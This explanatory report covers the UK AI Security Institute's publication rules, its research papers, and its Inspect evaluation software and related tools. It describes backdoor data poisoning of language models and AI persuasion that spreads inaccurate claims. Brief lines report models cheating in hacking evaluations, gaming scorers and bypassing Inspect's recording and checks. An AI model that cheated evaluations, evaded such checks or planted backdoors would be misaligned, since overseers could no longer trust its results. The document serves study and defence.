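Fiona Fox called the basic rule "totally sensible" because it stops a governing party from using the state's resources to win votes, but she objected to people applying it to scientists who didn't work for the government. The Science Media Centre, the Royal Statistical Society, Sense about Science and the Institute for Government raised this with Sue Gray, who was then in charge of the guidance at the Cabinet Office. By Fox's account, Gray agreed that it was overreach, and worried that some organisations were writing "guidance on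 guidance" that went beyond the original.

In 2018, the Cabinet Office added text stating that the principles "are not about restricting commentary from independent sources, for example academics", and that public bodies should not go further than the guidance when applying it. Later versions specify that this includes academics who also hold public appointments or non-executive roles in departments. Fox is a campaigner describing her own success, but the wording supports her account. The same wording appears in the local election guidance for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

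The reassuring sentence does not appear in the guidance for the 2024 general election. Fox wrote her message before the Cabinet Office published that guidance, and she planned to check that the changes were still in it. Their absence probably made little legal difference, because the guidance applies only to civil servants and the staff of public bodies. But a university press officer looking for reassurance in the guidance that June would not have found that sentence.

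The Alan Turing Institute's researchers are not civil servants, so they could publish freely during the campaign. On 29 May 2024, four days into the election period, the Turing Institute published work on AI threats to the election. According to Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024), it warned of deepfakes, false claims that candidates had withdrawn and confusion over how to vote. AISI's staff could have published little or nothing on the subject that week.

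The correction therefore helps AISI's outside co-authors much more than its employees. Suppose an Oxford academic and an AISI scientist had published a joint paper in April 2024. In June the academic could have discussed it with any journalist, while the AISI scientist would have needed permission and could have offered little more than facts about the method. The rules are less clear for someone who works at both a university and AISI, such as AISI's research director Chris Summerfield. The later wording covers academics with non-executive roles, but directing research inside a department doesn't sound like a non-executive role.

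If the joint paper were still unpublished when the campaign began, its outside academic co-author could comment on other people's research but would probably need the department's agreement to release AISI's results.

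## What research papers do the institute's scientists publish, and on what terms?

Scientists at AISI write papers about how to test AI models, how to protect them from misuse, and how they affect the people who talk to them. They normally post a paper on arXiv first, and some later appear at a conference or in a journal. AISI doesn't seem to publish a yearly total of its papers, and a search of arXiv would miss some.

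The closest substitute is the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) list of blog posts, which announces many of the papers. The table counts every post up to 26 October 2026, using an undated post's position in the list to estimate when it was published. The last column leaves out posts that AISI labelled "Organisation", which are mostly about partnerships, grants and institute news.

| Year | All posts | Posts without the "Organisation" label |
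|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 6 |
| 2025 | 33 | 24 |
| 2026, to 26 October | 41 | 32 |

The label is a rough filter. In 2024 it also covered three posts with test results, but even with those added, the 2024 figure is well under half the 2025 figure. The last column includes software releases and an incident report, which aren't papers, and omits any paper without a post.

AISI probably publishes many papers of that last kind. AISI (2025) listed ten papers that its staff were about to present at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Of those, only RepliBench, the self-copying benchmark, clearly has its own post on the blog.

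One NeurIPS paper, written with the research group EleutherAI, found that models resisted later tampering ten times better when harmful material was filtered out of their training data than when defences were added after training. Another reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that popular ones often fail to measure what they are supposed to. A third drew on a public competition, held by AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI, in which 2,000 people got AI agents to break their rules more than 60,000 times. Other NeurIPS papers dealt with insecure code, deception in a social game and the inner workings of neural networks.

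AISI publishes much less about some subjects. *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, left out details of its work on "dual-use science", meaning research that could help either a legitimate laboratory or someone building a weapon. The only two posts labelled as chemistry and biology are dated 26 October 2026.

Few of the NeurIPS papers would worry a press office. Three other studies from 2025 were more awkward for a government to publish.

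### Changing people's political opinions

Between December 2024 and May 2025, researchers from AISI and four universities had AI models try to change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues, including immigration, taxation and health. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

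Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to the effect. Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a mass of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies. With its help, a small open-source model went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

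Giving the models personal information added less than one point to their persuasive effect, although many people worry that AI will tailor arguments to each voter. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

Many of the factual claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to be why people were persuaded, since telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

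A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change. But they were paid volunteers, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may not choose to argue with a chatbot for that long in ordinary life.

The study could have drawn headlines about a government training AI to change voters' minds. It also showed that someone with modest resources could build a persuasive chatbot, and it criticised companies' products by name, including those of OpenAI, which AISI relies on for early access to its models. In one experiment, more than 30% of the claims made by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were inaccurate, a higher share than for the much older GPT-3.5.

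None of this delayed the paper much. The last experiment ended on 12 May 2025 and the preprint appeared in July, so the remaining analysis, writing and clearance took less than twelve weeks. The team put its code and materials online. Ethics committees at Oxford and MIT and a "Research Assurance board" at AISI approved the research. The mention of this board is one of the few public signs of an internal approval process, although the paper doesn't explain whether the board also decides what AISI may publish.

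*Science* published the final version on 4 December 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), on the same subject, lists it as its first reference. AISI's post *How do AI models persuade?*, published the same day as the *Science* version, reports the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy but names no company's model, calling the two versions of GPT-4o "two versions of the same frontier model". It also omits the preprint's warning that powerful people with access to the best training methods could use them to shape public opinion. Any short summary has to leave things out, and nothing public shows who chose these omissions, but they made the post more comfortable for OpenAI and for ministers.

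### Chatbots and the 2024 election

In the four days after the general election of July 2024, AISI surveyed 2,499 British adults about where they had found political information. The timing meant the survey avoided the pre-election restrictions. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* that 32% of chatbot users had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs, equivalent to 13% of everyone eligible to vote.

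The 13% is best read as an upper limit on the share of people who used chatbots for election information. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes these people as looking for information "directly relevant to their electoral choice". But the survey question covered "UK current affairs or political issues", with election information as one example, so asking a chatbot about a rail strike would have counted. On a direct question about which sources people had used to follow politics, only 9% chose chatbots, while 54% chose television.

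The researchers also ran randomised trials with 2,858 people to find out whether chatbots misinform their users. In the main trial, 1,147 participants researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral, and others used a search engine. Before and after, they used a seven-point scale to rate their belief in true and false statements.

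Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by similar amounts. The chatbot users also finished about two minutes sooner. In a further trial, the researchers found no difference when they told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter the user's existing opinions.

The paper's title slightly overstates its findings. Luettgau and colleagues estimated the difference between chatbots and search at 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. They had decided in advance to treat anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The plausible range extends beyond those limits, so the trial found no difference but couldn't rule out a small one. It also compared chatbots that mostly couldn't search the web with search engines that have since added AI summaries.

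Two of the findings were awkward for a politically impartial civil service, on a subject that was already sensitive. Researching the topics moved people towards progressive opinions and away from conservative ones, about as much with chatbots as with search. Of the survey respondents who felt that a chatbot had influenced their outlook, 63% thought the influence was liberal. A politician on the right could use either finding to political advantage. Both are in the paper, but AISI's blog post leaves them out.

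The paper went online in September 2025, 14 months after the survey. The trials must account for some of that time, but the paper doesn't give their dates, so readers can't tell whether clearance added to the delay. A Civil Service ethics committee approved the research under reference number 00001, which suggests it was the first study the committee had handled. New procedures are often slow, so this may also have contributed to the delay.

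### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting documents where an AI developer is likely to collect them, to corrupt the model trained on them. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone enters a particular phrase. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

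Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models of various sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Nearly the same small number of documents could poison models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The main experiments used a fairly harmless backdoor that made the models produce gibberish. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that companies give their models before release.

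AISI therefore helped publicise that a known attack is easier than experts had thought. In an ethics statement, Souly and colleagues accept that the paper could encourage attackers, but point out that earlier papers had already described the attacks and that they themselves had not demonstrated one that would work from start to finish. They also withheld their code and data.

Their main argument for publishing is that defenders act second, since the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. Anthropic added in its own announcement that the result is less useful to attackers than it looks, because their main difficulty is getting documents into the training data at all.

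This reasoning is fairly convincing for a large company with the staff to inspect its data, but less so for a small firm that downloads a ready-made model and trusts whoever built it. Still, withholding the result would have left developers relying on a false assumption, and the paper without its code gives an attacker limited help. Hackenburg and colleagues had released their code a few months earlier, although a method for making chatbots more persuasive could also help someone with bad intentions. So AISI doesn't seem to have a blanket rule about releasing code.

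The ethics statement presents publication as the researchers' own choice, saying they "have decided to release this work publicly". It doesn't mention the department's approval, which the civil service rules also require.

The release on 9 October 2025 was joint. AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to Anthropic's website for more. Davies and Gal (2025), who work at both AISI and Oxford, announced the results the same day on their Oxford research group's site.

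### What AISI tells recruits

AISI's job advertisements present publishing as part of the work. The advertisement *Cyber Security researcher* says the team aims to "carry out and publish scientific research", and the duties include writing research papers and blog posts. A 2026 advertisement for the Red Team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, offers opportunities to publish, money for conferences and "Freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure".

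Neither advertisement guarantees that AISI will let staff publish a particular paper, and neither mentions that papers need clearance. Both use the word "clearance" only for security vetting. The Red Team's advertisement also describes sharing findings with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, but doesn't mention the public. An applicant could reasonably expect to publish some of their work, but may want to ask at the interview how much of the team's output stays private.

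Geoffrey Irving, one of AISI's best-known recruits, joined in April 2024 after leading research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, published that October, he wrote that he joined mainly because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and because too few technical people were helping governments and companies to coordinate. He also found it a relief to stop doing work that might speed up AI development. He told TIME that without enough progress on safety, "I need to work on coordination instead". He did not give the freedom to publish as a reason for joining.

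Irving left in 2026 for family reasons and to start a non-profit research organisation. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he had expected to have to give up technical research to advise on policy. "This was a bad take!" he writes, because independent researchers could do far more than he had realised while working at a company. He also thinks that friction with the rest of government "has in many ways reduced over time", and that teams that use their freedom to get results tend to be given more of it.

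In an interview with Reed (2026) after leaving AISI, Irving said it had offered him a closeness to national security work, policymaking and other governments that companies had not. He found that foreign officials paid more attention to independent groups' research when AISI presented it alongside its own. A researcher with these priorities may be happy to write a paper that only a few officials read, but someone who hopes to return to a university might not be.

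Irving is one person, and he had a senior job. *Why I joined AISI* is a recruitment piece on the institute's own site, and in *Reflections on AISI* he encourages people to apply for his old post and says he will keep advising the institute. None of these accounts describes a paper going through clearance. A junior researcher who had waited months for permission might see things differently, but the disclosure rules would make it hard to say so in public, even after leaving, so the lack of public complaints is poor evidence that everyone is content.

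### Does it help to have outside co-authors?

AISI often works with outsiders. It described at least five of its ten NeurIPS papers as collaborations or as contributions to a larger project, and all three sensitive studies had authors from other organisations. The persuasion paper had ten authors. Five worked at AISI, and two of those five also worked at Oxford. The poisoning paper had 13 authors, four of whom worked at AISI.

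Working with universities probably makes publication easier. Academics at the London School of Economics or MIT expect to publish their work and, unlike civil servants, can complain to journalists if a department stops them. An official who wanted to block the persuasion paper would have had to explain the decision to four universities. University partners also bring their own ethics committees.

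But nobody outside government knows which papers AISI has decided not to publish, so outsiders can't compare the share of joint papers that are published with the share for papers by AISI staff alone. AISI may also choose outside partners mainly for projects that it already expects to publish. And each new partner might object to a draft, particularly if it is a company.

Working with universities poses little risk to AISI's independence, since they rarely have a commercial interest in the results. Working with companies poses more. Saffron Huang, a co-author of the voter study, worked at Anthropic, whose model Claude was among those tested. The paper concluded that developers' existing safeguards "may be sufficient" to prevent chatbots from misinforming people on average. The results were much the same for all the models, and there is no sign that Huang's involvement affected them. Even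 so, the conclusion would be more credible if every author had been independent of the companies.

Anthropic had a larger role in the poisoning study. Javier Rando, who was affiliated with the company, designed and ran the largest experiments with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. AISI's Alexandra Souly ran most of the smaller ones. The main result therefore depends on work by a company that AISI is supposed to assess, and outsiders would find it hard to check because the team withheld its code.

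AISI may have had little choice but to work with an AI company, since few organisations can train so many models from scratch. The result was also unflattering to Anthropic, which trains its models on public text and could be a target for the same attack. The persuasion study, which had no authors from AI companies, criticised named products most, but three papers are too few to show that company co-authors make AISI less critical. The poisoning paper lists who ran which experiments, so readers can judge how far to treat the result as AISI's own finding.

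## How was Inspect released, and how does it work?

Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, had been publicly available for nearly three weeks when Michelle Donelan, then the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced on 10 May 2024 that she had "cleared" it for open-source release. Ministers rarely mention clearance in public.

### Two release dates

The government described Inspect as "available from today" in its press release, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024). The AI Security Institute's blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists AISI's own announcement under an earlier date, 21 April.

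The software's records support the earlier date. The table combines the AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026), the package index entry for the institute's software, and data from Ecosyste.ms, a website that catalogues open-source projects.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2023 | AISI creates a repository for the code on GitHub, a code-sharing site |
| 3 April 2024 | AISI uploads versions 0.0.1 and 0.0.2 to the package index |
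| 21 April 2024 | AISI uploads version 0.3.2, the "Initial release" in its changelog |
| 26 April 2024 | Ecosyste.ms has read the repository's files by this date |
| 28 April to 7 May 2024 | AISI releases six more versions |
| 10 May 2024 | The government issues its press release |

The two uploads of 3 April may have been placeholders to reserve the name, since they aren't in the changelog. But the code was clearly public in April, before the publicity in May.

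AISI has used both dates. Its citation file, which researchers use to credit the software, gives 10 May, according to Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*. J.J. Allaire, the engineer who leads Inspect's development, also wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that AISI open-sourced the software in May. The blog post dated 21 April is a single sentence. AISI's website was new in May, so the institute probably added the post then and gave it the date of the first full version.

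No public document explains the 19-day gap. The engineers may have wanted a few early users to find faults before a minister drew attention to the product. The versions from those weeks fit this explanation. One added a command for viewing results, and others fixed problems with reading and displaying them.

The local elections on 2 May might also have contributed, since the press release came out eight days later. But the rules for local elections wouldn't obviously have prevented an announcement about testing software, so the first explanation seems more likely.

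### What the minister's statement shows

In the press release, Donelan says "I have cleared the AI Safety Institute's testing platform" and later "I have open sourced Inspect", but she does not say when she gave her approval. She may have agreed to the release before 21 April, with the announcement coming later. Or AISI's managers may have put the code online on their own authority, and she then approved the public launch.

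The first possibility seems more likely. Her words refer to open-sourcing the software, and officials would have taken a risk by publishing a new government product without asking the minister who was going to announce it. But settling the question would require the papers that officials sent her.

AISI's first big software release probably went to the Secretary of State, Donelan, for approval, even though the Civil Service Management Code requires only the department's approval. The quotation in the press release uses the word "cleared", which is civil service jargon that a press officer had little reason to use unless someone had asked her for approval. The quotation is weaker evidence of how much she decided, because press officers often draft ministers' quotations and tend to give the minister the credit. In the same release, Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, described the decision as something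 "we" were doing.

Donelan can't have approved every later version in the same way. AISI released at least 11 versions of Inspect in October 2026 alone, several with more than a dozen changes. No minister could usefully review changes such as a fix for how the software reads dates. She presumably cleared the project as a whole and left the updates to the engineers. This gives them more freedom than AISI's scientists appear to have, since each new paper needs its own approval. It may also help explain why new versions kept appearing during the 2024 general election campaign.

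### Why AISI gave the software away

Hogarth's main reason was coordination. In the press release he argued that organisations can't work together on safety testing without "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations". He hoped other institutes, companies and academics would use Inspect for their own tests and help improve it. Ten days later, in his progress report for the AI Security Institute, he described open source as a way to coordinate across borders and between institutions without common management.

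If two institutes write their tests in different software, one can't easily run the other's test, and a difference in their results may come from the software. Institutes that use the same framework can exchange a test as a file.

Hogarth also felt that AISI owed something to other developers. He named three open projects, GPT-NeoX, OLMo and Pythia, whose creators had released their models with the training and evaluation code, and he called Inspect "our effort to contribute back". Open evaluation code therefore already existed, and the press release claimed only that Inspect was the first AI safety testing platform led by a state-backed body to be released for wider use. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) overstates this by calling it the first open-source AI evaluation tool of any kind.

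Allaire (2024), in *Case study*, gave trust as another reason for making Inspect open, because outsiders can examine an open tool's methods. He also thought that openness made the institute a "thought leader" whose standards others would follow. Donelan made a similar point about Britain's position in the world. Giving the software away therefore also served the government's interests. A tool that other laboratories adopt probably gives AISI more influence over how they test than a report would.

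AISI released Inspect under the MIT licence, one of the shortest and most permissive in common use. Anyone may use, copy, change, share or sell the software, alone or as part of another product. Copies must keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The software comes with no warranty, and its authors accept no liability for any damage it causes.

Unlike some open-source licences, the MIT licence doesn't require people who modify the code to publish their changes. An AI company or a foreign army can build a private testing system on Inspect without telling AISI. AISI could stop releasing new versions, but it has no practical way to recall copies people already have.

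### The government's open-code policy

Government policy already favoured release. Britain committed in 2016 to making government code open source by default, according to *Open Source guidance* (2017). The Service Standard's point *Make new source code open* requires teams that build public services to publish all new code under a suitable licence or give "a convincing explanation" for keeping specific parts closed.

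More detailed guidance, *Making source code open and reusable*, dates from 2016 and was last updated in 2017. It says developers "must" open new code, with few exceptions. They may keep code closed if it would reveal a policy that the government hasn't announced, but must open it as soon as possible after the announcement. They may also withhold some security-sensitive code, such as code that protects against fraud. They must never put passwords or secret keys in the code.

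The Cabinet Office's *How to store source code* gives similar exceptions, and has become more relevant to AISI since the institute joined the department in July 2026.

None of these exceptions obviously applied to Inspect. It is a general tool for asking models questions and marking the answers, so it reveals no secret policy and protects nothing from fraud. The Service Standard may not strictly cover it, because Inspect isn't a public service like a passport application, but the more detailed guidance refers simply to new source code. Publishing Inspect therefore needed only the ordinary approval for any publication, not an exemption from the open-code policy. Neither Donelan nor Hogarth mentioned the policy in the press release, which presented publishing Inspect as a bold choice.

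AISI seems to have departed from the policy in one respect. Under the guidance, teams should write code in the open from the start, partly because checking it all for secrets at the end is slow and expensive. AISI created the repository in November 2023 and published its first full version five months later, so it probably wrote most of the early code in private. Under the same guidance, a team opening existing code should first check it for security flaws, poor documentation and "rude messages in comments".

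In practice, departments can ignore the policy without much consequence. In May 2026, NHS England told its teams to make public repositories private because AI systems might scan the code for weaknesses. According to OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), the decision followed reports of vulnerabilities found with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability AISI had evaluated in April.

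The Government Digital Service and DSIT, then AISI's parent department, responded on 14 May with *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. This guidance cites AISI's evaluation as evidence that attackers will find flaws faster, but still tells departments to keep code open by default, on the grounds that the flaws exist whether or not the code is public and that hiding code can reduce the pressure to fix them. Under the guidance, a department that wants an exception should write down who the attacker is, what publication would add and how harm could follow, then review the decision periodically.

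NHS England carried on regardless. Between May and November, about a third of the repositories of four NHS-related organisations disappeared from public view, according to *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026). Näder writes for a group that campaigns for free software, but links to a public list of the missing repositories. If a body as prominent as NHS England can do this for six months, AISI could probably have kept Inspect closed in 2024 fairly easily. The policy made release easier to justify, but AISI's leaders and their minister still had to want to release Inspect.

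The guidance also sets a minimum standard for public code, including a named owner and clear instructions for reporting security problems. Ecosyste.ms scanned Inspect's repository in August 2025, nine months before the new guidance, and found no file for either. AISI may have added these files since or provided the information elsewhere.

### Following one question through Inspect

Every Inspect evaluation has three main parts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the home page of the software's documentation. The dataset is a set of samples, each usually a question (the input) and the right answer or marking guidance (the target). The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. The scorer marks the answer. A task combines the three so that someone can run them with one command.

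Suppose AISI wants to know how well a model understands computer networks, and has written 200 short questions. A complete task could look like this:

```python
from inspect_ai.solver import generate, system_message
from inspect_ai.scorer import includes
from inspect_ai.dataset import json_dataset
from inspect_ai import Task, task

@task
def network_basics():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("questions.json"),
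        solver=[
            system_message("Answer in as few words as possible."),
            generate(),
        ],
        scorer=includes(),
    )
```

The questions are in a separate file, questions.json. One of its records might be:

```json
{"input": "Which port does HTTPS use by default?", "target": "443"}
```

HTTPS is the system that encrypts web traffic, and a port is a numbered channel on a computer. The question goes through Inspect as follows:

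1. Inspect reads the file and turns the record into a sample.
2. The solver adds the instruction to be brief and sends it to the model with the question. It doesn't send the target.
3. The model replies, for example, "Port 443".
4. The scorer looks for "443" in the reply, finds it and marks the answer correct.
5. Inspect does the same with the other 199 questions, many of them at the same time, and calculates the overall score.
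6. It saves the questions, replies and marks in a log.

The researcher can test another company's model by changing only the model's name in the command that starts the run. This makes it easy to ask several models the same questions in the same way.

Each part can affect the result. The scorer in this example would wrongly reject "four hundred and forty-three", and it would accept a reply that hedged by listing both 80 and 443. When answers are harder to match, Inspect can use a language model as the marker. The AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* does this for questions such as how to store passwords securely, which can have many good answers. By default the model under test marks its own answers. The researcher can choose a different model as the marker, and a government that published results would be wise to do so.

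The solver matters just as much. It can tell the model to reason step by step, then ask it to criticise its first answer and try again. A model may do better with this help, so the score reflects both the model and the solver.

Some abilities, such as hacking, don't show up in question-and-answer tests. To test them, a researcher can replace the simple solver with an agent, which lets the model use tools repeatedly, choosing each step based on the result of the last. A tool is a function that the model can call, for example to run a command on a computer. In the tutorial's capture-the-flag example, the model must find a piece of hidden text. It has tools for running commands and Python code, up to three attempts at the answer and a limit of 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the hidden text.

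A model that can run commands could damage the researcher's computer, so Inspect runs the commands in a sandbox. The example uses Docker, a common program for creating isolated environments. How well the sandbox is isolated depends on how people set it up, and AISI is still tightening the isolation. Since 14 October 2026, Inspect's Docker sandboxes have by default refused requests to let the model change files on the host computer. A fix two weeks later stopped agents from running commands in a way that bypassed Inspect's recording and checks.

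The log lets someone check an evaluation afterwards. For an agent, it includes the commands the model ran and their output. A researcher can open it in a browser to find out whether a wrong answer was due to the model, a badly worded question or a broken tool. Checking the logs of long runs is tedious, and AISI has since released separate tools to help.

### What 150 correct answers out of 200 means

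Suppose the model answers 150 of the 200 questions correctly. Its score is 75%, but a different set of 200 questions on the same subject would probably have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures how large such differences tend to be. Inspect can report it next to the score. For a share of correct answers p on n questions, the formula is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031

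The standard error is about 3.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, on either side of the score, so it runs from roughly 69% to 81%. If AISI repeated the test with many new sets of questions from the same large pool, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true score on the whole pool.

Now suppose a second model scores 80% on the same test. The 5-point gap could easily be luck, because the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, because both faced the same questions. Asking more questions also helps, but slowly. With 800 questions, four times as many, the first model's interval would still run from about 72% to 78%.

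The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If 50 of them were variations on a single problem, a model that couldn't solve that problem would fail all 50, and the real uncertainty would be larger than 3.1 points.

A score like this is most useful to a government for comparisons. If last year's best model got 50% on the same test under the same conditions, the rise to 75% is far too large to be luck and shows ministers that models are improving at something they care about. The score also gives them a figure that doesn't come from the company selling the model.

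But the standard error reflects only the uncertainty from which questions happened to be on the test, and a government has other reasons to doubt the score. The model may have seen the questions during training. If they were multiple choice with four options, a model that knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 75%. Test conditions matter too. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that letting agents use more computing power changed their measured ability. It also found in July that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A scorer that only looks for the hidden text gives the same score whether the model found it by hacking or by cheating.

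Above all, a 75% score doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Identifying the port that carries web traffic takes far less skill than breaking into a bank's computers. To find out whether a model makes an amateur more dangerous, researchers would need to compare what amateurs can do with and without its help. They would also need to check whether the version on sale refuses to help, which this test doesn't measure. Inspect can run tests that come closer to answering these questions, but someone has to design them, and ministers and the companies have to decide what score is too high.

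### Public software, private questions

AISI can publish Inspect and still keep its tests secret because the two are in separate files. The example task includes only the name of the question file, questions.json, so AISI could also publish the task, showing how it presents and scores the questions, without revealing them.

The main reasons for keeping test questions secret are that developers could train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless, and that some questions might help someone cause harm. Neither reason applies to the framework. The MIT licence also lets people keep whatever they build with Inspect private, so companies can use it for their own confidential tests.

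Keeping the questions secret also means keeping the logs secret or editing them heavily, because a log contains every question with its right answer. This is a loss, because the logs would be the best evidence for checking a published result. Allaire wrote that open source lets independent researchers "review and validate the platform's methodologies and results". This is true of the methods, since anyone can read the code and confirm that Inspect calculates a standard error properly. But if AISI reported that a model had scored 75% on a private test, outsiders couldn't repeat the test, look for badly marked answers or judge whether the questions were any good.

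## What other tools has the institute released, and who uses and maintains them?

Since Inspect came out, AISI has released seven more software tools and a guide to building a testing operation. Most of the tools extend Inspect, and people outside government now do much of the work on them.

### Eight releases in two years

The dates come mainly from the AI Security Institute's blog index. The date for Inspect Scout is when a guide to using it was published, so the code may have been public earlier.

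| Date | Release | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2024 | Inspect Evals | A collection of ready-made evaluations that run in Inspect |
| May 2025 | HiBayES | Works out the uncertainty in scores when questions or answers are related |
| 7 August 2025 | Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit | Isolated environments for testing agents |
| 22 October 2025 | ControlArena | Experiments on keeping AI agents under control |
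| 25 February 2026 | Inspect Scout | Searches evaluation logs for behaviour that a score hides |
| 18 June 2026 | Engineering Playbook | A guide to the infrastructure behind AISI's evaluations |
| August 2026 | optstop | Ends an evaluation when more runs would add little |
| 7 October 2026 | Transect | Turns the log of a long agent run into an interactive report |

The early problem was getting benchmarks to run. When Allaire announced Inspect Evals, he complained that organisations were each writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, so nobody reviewed anyone else's code. Benchmarks for agents were especially slow to set up. Inspect Evals let researchers run one with a single command.

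By 2026 the harder problem was understanding what an agent had done over a very long run. Inspect Scout uses language models to search transcripts of these runs. According to the AI Security Institute, these searches can show that an agent failed because of a bug or a refusal rather than because the task was too hard.

Transect builds on Scout. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the tool on a test of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The tool showed that the agents had spent most of their effort on operational work and writing up, with little sign of sustained thinking about hypotheses, which a final score would not have revealed. A language model assigns the labels behind such findings and can get them wrong, so the report links each label to the passage it describes.

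The Engineering Playbook covers the work surrounding a test, including isolating agents, controlling spending on commercial models and running large models on supercomputers. AISI suggests that organisations could use it for "building their own AISI". AISI showed the Playbook to other countries' institutes in Seoul in July 2026, according to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

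### How Inspect Evals checks contributions

AISI started Inspect Evals with Arcadia Impact, which runs AI safety projects, and Canada's Vector Institute. At first, almost anyone could contribute. Volunteers rewrote published benchmarks to run in Inspect and submitted the code as pull requests, which maintainers reviewed before adding the code to the project. The maintainers preferred benchmarks that researchers already cited, that still challenged frontier models and that had published scores to compare with the new version's.

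In a funding appeal from autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact said its reviewers aimed to respond to a pull request within three days and to follow-up messages within 24 hours. One contributor, Anthony Duong, recalled that the maintainers tested his changes themselves and reviewed five of his six pull requests within three working days.

These checks missed many problems. That September, six AISI staff and two from the American institute, CAISI, sent the maintainers detailed feedback. Some evaluations crashed. Others failed silently, for example because a model had gamed the scoring or its tools were set up badly. Users who didn't trust the code ran their own checks first, duplicating effort that the collection was supposed to save.

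The contribution rules are now much tighter. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the package page for the November release, the maintainers accept code only from contributors they have approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload an Inspect log that demonstrates it. The maintainers then use the log to judge the fault's cause and severity. People with a new evaluation keep the code in their own repository and add a listing to a register that points to it.

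Asking for logs is sensible because a maintainer can see the fault without reproducing it. The register is more of a compromise. It saves the maintainers work but leaves each author responsible for keeping the code running, and many researchers lose interest in a benchmark after publishing the paper. The maintainers probably made the change to reduce their workload, since they had been short of reviewers for at least a year.

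### How optstop decides when to stop

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often ask it repeatedly. With 200 questions and ten attempts at each, a test has 2,000 trials. Evaluators usually fix that number in advance, even though the score may settle much earlier. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some frontier evaluations use hundreds of millions of tokens, so unnecessary trials can waste a lot of computation.

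The optstop software checks the precision of the score during the run. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how it calculates a credible interval after each batch of answers. This is a range that has a stated probability, 97% by default, of containing the model's true score, provided the statistical assumptions hold. If the interval runs from L to U, the main rule is to stop when:

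U − L < δ

The evaluator chooses δ. If it is 0.05, the run ends once the interval is less than 5 percentage points wide.

In the earlier example of a model that got 75% on 200 questions about computer networks, the 97% interval would be roughly 13 points wide, so optstop would continue. By the simple formula for the standard error, the interval would shrink to 5 points after about 1,400 independent answers. Repeated answers to one question aren't independent, so optstop uses a hierarchical model, which groups answers by question and treats the questions as part of a wider group. HiBayES takes the same approach, but analyses the data after the evaluators have collected it.

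The rule also works on single questions. If a model keeps getting one right, optstop can stop asking it while continuing with the others.

Some scores vary so much that reaching the target would take an impractical number of trials, so the software has a second stopping rule. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops if the line is nearly flat, because more answers are no longer making the score much more precise.

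Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare. Suppose a model can break into a network once in 200 attempts. After 100 failures, its estimated success rate would be zero with a narrow interval, and an evaluator who stopped there could miss that the model can break in. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, δ, so a 5-point target effectively becomes a 1-point target.

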